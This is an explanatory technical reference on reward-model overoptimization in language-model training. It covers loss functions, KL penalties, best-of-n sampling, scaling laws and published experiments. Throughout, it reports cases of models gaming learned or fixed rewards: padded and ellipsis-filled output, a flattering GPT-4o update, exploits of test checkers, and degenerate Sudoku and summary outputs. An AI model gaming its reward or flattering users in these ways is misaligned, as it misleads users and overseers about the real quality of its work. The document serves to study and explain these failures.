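# Reward-model overoptimization: artifacts without precedent in human writing

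## Training a language model against a learned reward model

Developers train a language model to produce text that a second network, the reward model, scores highly. In reward-model overoptimization, the scores keep rising past a certain point while readers find the text worse. The output fills with padding, stock hedges, odd formatting and overused words, and in extreme cases it turns into gibberish. Such a pattern may have come from the human writing that the model imitates and only become more frequent through training against the reward model, or it may have arisen during this training without any human example. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what happens at each stage of training and where human text is used.

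### From human text to a score

Training begins with pretraining, which adjusts the network's parameters to predict what comes next in documents such as news articles, code and forum conversations. Anthropic's essay *The persona selection model* (2026) likens the result to a very sophisticated autocomplete engine. For any prompt, the pretrained model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and therefore to every possible response. The model's tendencies before any reward training are its language prior.

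The next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers continue the same kind of training on a smaller collection of examples that show the behaviour they want. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes the whole sequence for one task at OpenAI, summarizing Reddit posts. The filtered collection held 123,169 posts, each with a summary by the person who wrote the post. All training up to this point is imitation, which has known weaknesses. The training objective does not distinguish between an invented fact and a slightly wrong synonym, and it trains the model to assign probability to poor examples as well as good ones.

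Developers therefore collect comparisons, in which a labeler reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 such judgments on Reddit summaries. Labelers agreed with the researchers on about 77% of a test subset, and the researchers agreed with one another on about 73%, so the data contained considerable disagreement. Some developers use an AI judge instead of people. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the reward model then approximates another model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots.

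The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra output layer that yields a single number. Developers train it on the comparisons with a pairwise loss:

loss = −log σ(score of the preferred response − score of the rejected response)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives the preferred summary 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model in effect assigns a probability of σ(1), about 0.73, to the labeler's choice, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be σ(−1), about 0.27, and the loss about 1.31. Training lowers the average loss by raising the scores of preferred responses relative to those of rejected ones.

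The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same loss as 1.5 and 0.5. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states formally that the comparisons determine rewards only up to a shift that can vary from prompt to prompt. A score therefore has no absolute meaning, and researchers fix a zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues set theirs so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

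### Reinforcement learning on the score

In the last stage the score becomes the target. The language model in training, which the literature calls the policy, produces a response to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm then changes the policy's parameters so that responses with high scores become more probable and responses with low scores less so. Stiennon and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much the policy can change at each step. A frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, the reference model, stays alongside as a point of comparison. The objective is:

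maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

In this expression, x is a prompt, y is a response from the policy π, r is the reward model's score, and E is the average over prompts and responses. The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from that of the reference model, π₀. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the natural logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. The unit is the nat. If the policy is ten times as likely as the reference model to give a certain response, that response contributes log 10, or about 2.3 nats. With the weight β set at 0.1, the penalty lowers that response's score by 0.23.

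The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward model usually scores a response once, at the end, while developers spread the penalty over its tokens. The score therefore does not indicate which words earned it. If an accurate summary happens to open with a certain phrase, one high score makes both the accuracy and the phrase more likely, and only many further samples can separate their effects.

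Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the output close to the sort of text on which the reward model trained. The objective has an exact solution, which *From Approximation to Emergence* describes as the reference model's distribution tilted by the exponentiated reward. Each response's original probability is multiplied by e^(r/β), and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. A high enough reward can therefore make up for a very low original probability.

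PPO usually trains an additional network, the critic, to predict the average score a prompt will yield. According to *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), recent pipelines often drop the critic and instead use estimators that work from groups of responses. The paper still uses the pairwise loss and penalized objective described above.

Best-of-n sampling also optimizes against a reward model, but without training the policy. The policy produces n responses, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. The kept responses follow a different distribution from ordinary ones, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives its KL divergence from the starting policy as log n − (n − 1)/n. This is about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, the distribution stays fairly close to the starting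 policy's even when n is very large.

Developers train against a learned score because it improves text. In the Reddit experiment, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback wrote summaries that human judges preferred to the human-written references 61% of the time. For a model about ten times larger trained only with supervised fine-tuning, the figure was 43%.

### Where the score and the quality part

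The reward model's score is a proxy for the true quality developers want, meaning how good people would judge the text to be on careful reading. Gao and colleagues use "overoptimization" for the point at which more optimization against the proxy starts to harm the true objective. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his book on reinforcement learning from human feedback, repeats the definition that optimizing the proxy makes the true objective get better, then get worse. The early improvement matters because it can mislead people. Training against a reward model that was useless from the start would also produce bad text, but without that improvement.

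Measuring true quality throughout a training run would take a very large number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They could then score every response with both the proxy and gold models and see how the two scores diverged. Because the gold model is itself a learned network, this comparison shows how one model's errors diverge from another's, but only indirectly how either diverges from human readers.

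Overoptimization differs from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. In his course lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert explains that an overoptimized policy does get better at the proxy, even on unseen prompts, while the proxy diverges from what users want. His main example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025 and withdrew three days later because it endorsed nearly anything users told it. OpenAI had included a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The update did well on offline benchmarks, and users in comparison trials preferred it to the previous version. Expert testers had remarked that it felt off, but no test in the release process measured flattery.

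From here on, "artifact" means a recurring feature of a model's output that appears because the reward model overrates it. For example, numbered steps in repair instructions are an artifact if they become more common during training because they raise the score without helping readers, but an improvement if they make the instructions easier to follow.

The problem arises because a learned reward model, unlike a fixed test, has no default score for unfamiliar text. For mathematics and programming, developers can often use a program that returns 1 if the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise, so gibberish earns 0. A reward model computes a number for any string, and the pairwise loss doesn't determine that number for kinds of text that never appeared in the comparisons. The network extrapolates, and the resulting score may be high. Stiennon and colleagues trained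 their reward model on comparisons among summaries of Reddit posts, a range they called relatively narrow, but it would still have scored a shopping list or a string of punctuation.

High accuracy on held-out comparisons gives limited protection against overoptimization, because those comparisons come from the same population as the training data, and optimizing the policy changes that population. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the subject, notes that a reward model has to stay reliable in the parts of the output space that optimization pushes the policy toward. Wang and colleagues describe these as regions where the evaluator had little training data and its score depends mainly on superficial correlates of quality.

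Fixed tests are exploitable too. A checker that tests only the final answer will accept a lucky guess with fabricated reasoning. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studies such cheating in a test environment built for the purpose. It reports that one coding model's exploit rate on a separate programming benchmark rose from 0.04 before training to 0.41 after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But a programmer can read a test and see what it leaves out, whereas a reward model's errors are spread across its parameters. Researchers mostly discover those errors by optimizing against the score and examining the resulting outputs.

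### The inheritance claim and three grades of artifact

On one view, language models inherit these exploits from human text, and training merely selects among them. A policy enters reinforcement learning as an imitator of human writing. It then learns from its own responses, so the algorithm cannot reinforce a response that the policy never produces. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) states that, for mathematical problems, there is no successful reasoning to reinforce when none of the sampled attempts is correct. If the same holds for tricks that please a reward model, then padding, hedging and flattery came from human writing, and the optimizer only amplified them.

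The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning draws on what a model could already produce comes from research on reasoning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave models before and after reinforcement learning many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the untrained ones overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, the untrained version of a 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The paper concluded that the untrained models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. Its rewards came from fixed checkers, though, and a result about correct proofs does not necessarily apply to text that exploits a learned score. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) still describes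 the question as debated even for reasoning.

A related but broader claim appears in Anthropic's essay *The persona selection model*, which proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many human-like characters and that later training refines one of them, the assistant. The full version does not rule out that later training teaches new abilities, and it says that how far such training only draws out what was already there is very poorly understood. It also says that behaviour extremely different from that of any real person, fictional character or other persona would be evidence against the proposal.

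Weighing artifacts as evidence of that sort requires judging how closely human writing matches each one. This reference uses three grades of closeness, which are its own and not established terms. The examples are invented.

- An amplified pattern is one that people also write, but far less often: a chatbot ends nine answers in ten with "I hope this helps!", where people on a help forum do so once in thirty.
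- A misplaced pattern is one that people write in some settings and the model produces where no person would: a letter of condolence arrives with bold headings and a list of key takeaways.
- Unprecedented text has no counterpart in human writing: "thorough thorough %% of the seventh indeed clarity" outscores every sensible answer to a question about tax.

The borders are not sharp, because whether a pattern counts as misplaced depends on how finely one divides the settings in which people write. Since someone has surely typed nonsense at some point, a counterpart has to be a kind of writing that people produce for some purpose of their own, not just a chance match between strings.

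## How reinforcement learning reaches text the starting model would almost never write

Reinforcement learning trains the policy only on responses that the policy produces, yet it can move the policy from ordinary prose to strings that the reference model would almost never generate. The training objective determines which responses the policy would favour if training ran to completion, and the search procedure determines whether training finds them.

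### The optimum of the penalized objective

For a single prompt x, writing out the KL divergence puts the score and the penalty under one average over the policy's responses:

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))]

The exact solution mentioned earlier, the tilted reference distribution, is in symbols:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x), the sum of the numerators over all responses, does the rescaling. Solving the formula for the score gives r = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z. With this in place of r, the π₀ terms cancel and the objective becomes:

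β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short version of this proof.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. Multiplying the reference model's prior probability for a response by the weight of the evidence, e^(r/β), gives the posterior probability, π*. A small β makes a given score count as stronger evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that a strong penalty makes the update modest. Korbak and colleagues show that with no penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or divides it among any that tie. This collapse would happen even if the reward captured human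 preferences perfectly.

Under the Bayesian reading, the trained policy can produce only responses that had a positive probability under the reference model, because no amount of evidence can raise a prior probability of zero. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a language model's output layer gives every allowed token some positive probability. Every finite string of those tokens therefore has a positive probability too, whether it is gibberish or a good answer. A response's presence in the prior is thus no evidence that a person ever wrote anything like it, so it doesn't support the inheritance claim. It is more useful to ask how improbable the response was under the reference model.

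### A rare response takes over

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible responses. Response A has a starting probability of 0.49, a true quality of 0.9 and a reward-model score of 0.62. Response B has the same starting probability, a quality of 0.6 and a score of 0.48. Response C has a starting probability of only 0.02 and the lowest quality, 0.4, but it scores highest, at 0.64, because the reward model rewards a spurious feature that C has a lot of.

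On ordinary samples this reward model looks sound. It ranks A above B, its scores correlate positively with quality, and a tester would meet C about once in fifty responses. Gans computes the average quality before training, 0.743, and its limit as β approaches zero, 0.4. The tilting formula gives the values in between:

| β | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Average score | Average quality |
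|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 0.002 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.640 | 0.401 |

Quality improves at first because the policy shifts probability from B to A. Once B has gone, the score can rise further only if C replaces A. The ratio of C's probability to A's is (0.02/0.49) · e^(0.02/β), which reaches 1 when β is about 0.006. Below that value, C's 0.02 higher score makes it more likely than A, even though A was 24.5 times as likely at the start. The average score rises all the way down the table, so it doesn't show when quality starts to fall.

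### What an artifact costs in nats

The same arithmetic works for any feature of a response. Suppose a feature appears in a small share p of the reference model's responses and always adds g to the score. At the optimum, the odds of seeing the feature are p/(1 − p) · e^(g/β). The odds are even when g/β is about log(1/p), which is the feature's threshold in nats. The probabilities and most of the gains in the following examples are invented.

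Suppose a word appears in 1 out of 10,000 of the reference model's responses and adds 0.5 to a response's score. Using it in every response produces a KL divergence of log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, so the gain in score exceeds the KL penalty once β falls below about 0.054. The word's frequency rises abruptly around that value, from about 1.5% of responses at β = 0.1 to 69% at 0.05 and more than 99.9% at 0.03.

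Producing a whole phrase can require less divergence from the reference model than producing a single unusual word. Suppose the reference model gives the first token of a ten-token closing line a probability of 1 in 1,000, and each later token a probability of 0.9 given the tokens before it. If the trained model always writes this line, the first token adds 6.9 nats of divergence and the other nine add about 0.9, for a total of 7.9. The reference model has learned the phrase as a unit, so training only has to make its beginning more likely.

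Suppose each token in a particular 2,048-token string of gibberish has a probability of one in a million given the tokens before it. Each token then adds 13.8 nats to the penalty before it is multiplied by β, and the whole string adds about 28,300. If the string scores 26 points higher than a normal answer, a gap taken from the gibberish scores discussed in a later section, the extra reward exceeds the penalty only when β is below about 0.0009. Compared with the favourite word, the string gains 52 times as much reward but incurs about 3,000 times the penalty at the same β.

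The reward model may score many such strings equally highly, and their probabilities then add up. If any of 1,000 tokens works equally well at each position, the required KL divergence from the starting model halves to about 14,100 nats. The threshold doubles to about 0.0018, which is still about a thirtieth of the threshold for the favourite word.

These thresholds depend on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a β of 0.05 can be a strong penalty with one reward model and a weak one with another.

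When training penalizes divergence from the starting model, short tics incur a small penalty and long gibberish a large one. The penalty also favours patterns the starting model has already largely learned, such as stock phrases. Penalized training should therefore mainly amplify existing patterns, however the reward model scores gibberish. If a released model never writes gibberish, the reason may be the penalty rather than a low score from the reward model.

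Without the KL penalty, the objective does not discourage text that the reference model would almost never write. Gao and colleagues set the penalty coefficient β to zero in all their reinforcement learning runs except those that tested the penalty itself. PPO still limits each update, but it measures the change from a recent version of the policy. This slows the drift from the reference model without limiting how far it can go.

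### Two ways of searching

An algorithm may fail to reach the optimum. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning can find very different responses even when they use the same score.

Best-of-n sampling is a limited search, as the formula for its KL divergence from the reference model shows. Each response has a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the reference model's responses that score lower. Ordinary samples have a density of 1 across this range, while the best of n samples has density n·u^(n−1), which is concentrated near the top. The KL divergence is the logarithm of that second density averaged over the best-of-n distribution, or log n + (n − 1) · E[log u]. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Ties in score lower the divergence, so Wahi treats the formula as an upper bound. Gao and colleagues used n up to 60,000, which gives only about 10 nats.

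Since the density never exceeds n, best-of-n can't make any response more than n times as likely as it was under the policy. It is likely to find only what the policy writes at least about once in n tries. When n is 16, the favourite word from the earlier example appears in at most 0.16% of the chosen responses. With 10,000 draws, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains it. The gibberish string has a probability of about 1 in 10^12,288, so no practical number of draws would be likely to produce it.

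Reinforcement learning samples from a policy that earlier updates have already changed, so small gains can compound. Gao and colleagues describe best-of-n as a very local search around the initial policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning builds on the previous one, which is also why it produces a far larger KL divergence from the initial policy.

Suppose that the reference model uses "crucial" at least once in a tenth of its responses, at least twice in a hundredth, and that each further use is ten times rarer. Suppose also that the reward model adds a little to the score for every use. Six uses then occur in one response out of a million, and the best of 1,000 samples will typically contain about three. Training first makes single uses more common. If it raises the chance of each further use from 1 in 10 to 1 in 2, six uses occur in one response out of 64, and a batch of a few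 hundred samples will contain several examples. The algorithm can then reinforce those, which makes eight or ten uses likely enough to appear in later batches, without ever having needed a one-in-a-million sample.

This kind of climb requires a score that distinguishes between nearby responses. A pass/fail checker usually gives no credit for a half-finished proof, and eight failed attempts at a hard problem all earn 0. An algorithm that compares each attempt with the group's average learns nothing from them. A reward model might give the same eight attempts scores from −1.4 to −0.9. Because the scores differ, the algorithm can learn some way to raise the score from nearly every batch. For example, it can learn that a slightly padded answer scores slightly higher.

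Even with a graded score, however, training may not reach a high-scoring artifact if the responses along the way score lower. For example, if one nonsensical fragment in a good answer lowers the score, training will remove it, even if a response made up entirely of such fragments would score higher than any sensible one.

### Weights, selection and prompts

Developers can also optimize for a score by rewriting a model's instructions. Wahi compares this method with changing the model's weights and selecting among its samples. His comparison relies on mathematics and published observations, and includes a small numerical example but no new experiments on language models.

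The illustration has five possible outputs and a starting quality of 0.31. In one version, the proxy overrates two poor outputs with starting probabilities of 0.035 and 0.005. Exponential tilting, which stands in for training the weights, first raises quality to about 0.67, but quality falls to 0.40 by β = 0.05. Best-of-n raises quality to 0.68, but it then falls toward 0.10 as n grows to 4,096. Wahi represents prompt changes with a deliberately narrow family of distributions. Their quality ends at 0.60 because they cannot concentrate entirely on the output that the proxy overrates most.

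In another version, the largest error falls on the most common output, which has a starting probability of 0.5 and no value. Tilting and selection now reduce quality from the start, and the prompt family ends at 0.04. A restricted search gives some protection against rare errors in the reward model but very little against common ones. It also gives very little protection against artifacts that people already write fairly often, since any of the three methods can reach them.

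Wahi also cites a production system in which a revised prompt raised the pass rate for a model's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the vocabulary that the AI judge preferred, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. Favoured words can spread through a system's output without any change to its weights.

A policy's KL divergence from the starting policy does not measure how much it exploits the proxy. Wahi constructs one set of policies that moves up to 0.280 nats away and another that moves only 0.013, and the nearer set exploits the proxy more because it shifts probability toward the overrated output. Wahi also gives a general guarantee that if the reward model's error varies over a range of width M, the average error can grow by at most M · √(KL/2). For best-of-16, at 1.8 nats, this bound is already about 96% of M, so the guarantee is close to useless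 even for quite mild optimization.

### The dispute over the base model's range

Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning takes a model beyond the range of its base model, the model before that training. They usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Yue and colleagues argued that it does not. Their base models solved more problems than the trained ones when k was large, and they gave several other kinds of evidence.

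Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest school-level problems it had answered correctly, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. In one training run, the success rate for single attempts at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. They also measured how probable the trained model's responses were under the base model, and found that they resembled the responses the base model was most likely to write. This is the most direct evidence for the inheritance view because it concerns the text and not just the answer, but it covers only two problems. They concede that random tokens would produce a correct solution given an astronomically large number of attempts, so their conclusion applies to realistic numbers of attempts.

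Liu and colleagues took the opposite side in *ProRL* (2025), claiming in the title that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the boundaries of reasoning. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), contrasts the view that reinforcement learning never introduces choices from outside the base model's distribution with the view that it can discover new solutions when given unfamiliar tasks and enough training time. The survey concludes that the outcome depends on how close a task is to what the base model can already do.

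Several later experiments suggest that reinforcement learning more often selects responses the starting model can already produce than discovers new ones. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved only after training, when tested on its single most likely answer. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples and succeeded in 23.5% of individual samples. A response with that probability has a surprisal of about 1.4 nats, which is far from rare. The paper also found that longer training modestly improved reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter base model solved more problems than its trained version when each had 64 attempts, though the test had only 30 problems.

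*Select and Improve* (2026) controlled what models knew before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning them on solutions that reasoned forward, backward or in a mixture of both. On harder problems, models that had seen only one strategy stopped improving at about 60% accuracy for forward reasoning and 50% for backward. The model that had seen both did better because training taught it which strategy suited each problem, but it did not invent a new one.

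Other results suggest that reinforcement learning can somewhat expand what a model is able to produce. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The paper suggests that earlier studies saw no such gain because fine-tuning had already shown their models solutions to the same questions. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments also used pretrained models that had not been fine-tuned, and the base model often overtook the trained one only after more than 32 attempts. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), a trillion-parameter model's pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its pass@1 kept rising. Even so, the paper's interpretation is that training first brought out latent patterns from pretraining.

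There is better evidence that reinforcement learning does more than exaggerate the base model's existing preferences. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) found that reinforcement learning brought robust gains when it rewarded correct answers, but limited gains when it sharpened the model's own distribution. Zhang and colleagues found that sharpening a 4-billion-parameter base model gave no consistent improvement on competition problems. When they let the trained model choose the token wherever the two models' top choices differed, about 4% of positions, the base model recovered 90.5% of the gain. Changing those few tokens also made the responses nearly twice as long, even though the base model wrote the rest of the text.

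In the same experiment, the trained model opened with "Alright, I have this problem" so consistently that 16 responses contained only 3.2 distinct openings on average, compared with 15.6 for the base model. The training reward came from checking answers, not from a learned model that scores style, even though the repetition looks like a typical reward-model artifact. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%. A phrase can therefore spread because it improves accuracy, so repetition alone doesn't show that a reward model scores the phrase too highly.

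Most of this research uses tasks with checkable answers, so its bearing on reward models is limited. Pass@k also detects only responses that the base model is likely to produce within k attempts. A response that appears about once in 1,024 attempts corresponds to about 7 nats, less than the figure for the favourite word in the example above. And a response that passes a sound mathematical test has to contain a correct answer, which keeps it fairly close to the mathematics in the pretraining data. A high score from a learned reward model doesn't require a correct answer. The closest equivalent for artifacts would be to repeat Yue and colleagues' probability check, computing how likely the reference model was to write each artifact before training. A low probability would not establish whether people write such text, because the reference model only approximates human writing.

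## How quality falls as the score keeps rising, and what slows the fall

In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (2022), Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues trace the high scores that reward models give to bad text to three causes: mistakes in the labels, accidental correlations in the data, and kinds of text the data do not cover. They tested each cause with small models on translation, summarization and Sudoku. In the Sudoku task, a model receives the first 36 to 80 digits of a grid and writes the rest. The reward comes from a learned classifier, but a simple rule can check whether the finished grid is valid, which gives an exact measure of true quality.

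### Where a reward model's errors come from

The experiment on label mistakes used a million grids, half labelled valid and half invalid. Among the grids labelled valid, 500 were really invalid, and these were the only grids in the set that ended in 7. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on test data, but it accepted all of the 1,000 new invalid grids ending in 7 that it was given. A model trained only by imitation completed 74.7% of grids correctly. After reinforcement learning against the classifier, the average reward was above 0.8 and about 85% of the completions ended in 7, but fewer than 15% were valid. So mislabelling 0.05% of the grids was enough to ruin the policy. These errors were unusually easy to exploit, though, because they all shared one visible feature, and Pang and colleagues did not repeat the test on ordinary language.

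Accidental correlations do occur in real translation data. Expert annotators marked the errors in Chinese-to-English translations, and a reward model learned to predict which tokens were error-free. The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as error-free. During reinforcement learning, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose to more than three quarters. The translations' overlap with human references, measured by BLEU score, never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 for the model trained by imitation.

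When Pang and colleagues retrained the reward model and the translator, the favoured token was "conduct". It made up only 0.01% of the tokens in the annotated data, and about 95% of its uses were free of error. The policy then wrote that countries "have been able to conduct the evidence" where the reference translation had them reporting it. In another run, "in accordance with" became frequent. These are misplaced patterns, since people often write "conduct" but no translator would put it there. The phrase changed from run to run, which suggests that it depended on the errors of the particular reward model and not on human writing alone.

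The clearest example of overoptimization on text outside the reward model's training data is a summarizer that had to write one summary faithful to several articles. The shortest summary in that data had seven tokens, but after reinforcement learning, more than 90% of the policy's summaries had two or fewer. A summary that short can hardly contradict an article, and nothing in the data had trained the reward model to give it a low score for being useless.

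A German-to-English translator became repetitive in a similar way. Its reward model's training data contained almost no repetitive translations, and for long passages the reward model scored repetitive translations slightly higher on average (42.7) than those with a normal amount of repetition (42.3). Repetition increased as the score rose, even under a fairly strong KL penalty. The source of this artifact is harder to identify, because models trained purely by imitation also tend to give repetitive text a high probability, a fault that is not in the human text they learned from.

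These causes affect the inheritance claim differently. Label mistakes and accidental correlations involve features that were present in the comparisons, so a person or a model had already written them, although the policy may use them in new places. Missing coverage can involve features that never appeared in the comparisons, so it is the most likely reason when unprecedented text scores highly.

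### Measuring the rise and fall

The experiments by Pang and colleagues show that quality can fall, but not how the fall depends on the amount of optimization. The foundational measurement of that relationship is the gold-model experiment by Gao and colleagues, which used GPT-3 models throughout. The policy usually had 1.2 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models ranged from 3 million to 3 billion. The 6-billion-parameter gold model labeled 100,000 comparisons, always marking the response it scored higher as preferred, and the researchers held out a tenth of them for testing. They then shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

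Both of their formulas use the distance d = √KL, where KL is the divergence from the starting policy. The gold score R follows

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β are fitted separately for each method and each reward model. Here, β describes how quickly the gains erode and is unrelated to the penalty weight, which is also written β elsewhere.

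Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at log d = α/β − 1.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | α/β | e^(α/β) |

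With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to n of about 1,400. The score is 0.99 at n = 16, 1.25 at the peak and still 1.16 at n = 60,000. It would return to zero only at 25 nats, which requires about 200 billion samples per prompt. Best-of-n can therefore waste a lot of computation, but in this example it could hardly make the text worse than it was at the start.

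Reinforcement learning has no such safeguard. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, also invented, its gold score peaks at 1.79 after about 20 nats and falls back to zero at about 148 nats. Training beyond that point makes the responses worse than those of the untrained policy.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, then ran the experiment up to 60,000, where the formula still predicted the gold score well. They are less sure of the formula for reinforcement learning. It implies an infinitely steep rise at d = 0, so it cannot be right near the start. They found no good formula for the proxy score.

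Larger reward models delayed the fall in quality. In the reinforcement learning runs, α hardly changed with the reward model's size, while β declined smoothly as the model grew. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the reward models did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons brought a substantial improvement, but repeating the same comparisons four times brought none.

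The gold score of a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same divergence as that of the 1.2-billion-parameter one, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The larger policy gained less from training because it started out better. This suggests that a more capable policy does not exploit the reward model faster, though comparing only two sizes is weak evidence.

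Human judges had already found the same rise and fall in quality in the 2020 summarization experiment. The gold model made it possible to trace the whole curve, but its labels are correct by definition, so the setup leaves out the errors real labelers sometimes make when they choose a response that only appears good.

### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues use David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of the ways this happens, two of which matter most here.

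The regressional effect comes from noise in the proxy score. Suppose the score is true quality plus an independent random error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better, because half of the extra score is error. If the error has three times the variance of quality, the same response is on average only half a point better. The effect makes gains smaller than the score suggests, but a higher score still means higher expected quality.

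The extremal effect arises when optimization reaches text unlike the training data, where the relation between score and quality changes. Suppose that in the training comparisons, answers with two references beat answers with one, which beat answers with none. A reward model may learn that every additional reference improves an answer. An answer with forty references would then score extremely well but be unreadable, and selecting for the score would lower quality.

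Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to the extremal effect, and they take the smooth decline of β as reward models grow as a sign that larger ones extrapolate better. The other two kinds in the classification add little here. In the causal kind, the rewarded feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it, which would look much like the regressional effect in these experiments. The adversarial kind requires a policy that actively manipulates its reward model, and they thought their models were too weak to do that.

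The argument by elimination is incomplete because the proof that noise alone cannot lower quality assumes that quality is normally distributed and that noise is either normal or very small. Noise with occasional enormous values can behave differently, and that possibility matters for the KL penalty.

### How much optimization a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ. The average gain over the starting policy then satisfies

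gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here K is the limit on the policy's KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The bound is the lower of two limits. The first depends on the data. The best of m draws from a normal distribution lies roughly σ√(2 log m) above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, so even someone who knew the best of them could gain no more than about σ√(2 log(2pM)). The second limit applies however good the data is: a policy that stays within K nats can gain at most σ√(2K). Once K passes roughly log(pM), the data has no more information to guide further optimization. If p were 0.01, for example, 300,000 comparisons would support about 8 nats.

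To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded each proxy's highest average gold score on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 sampled responses per prompt. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve based on √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in best-of-n results, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M.

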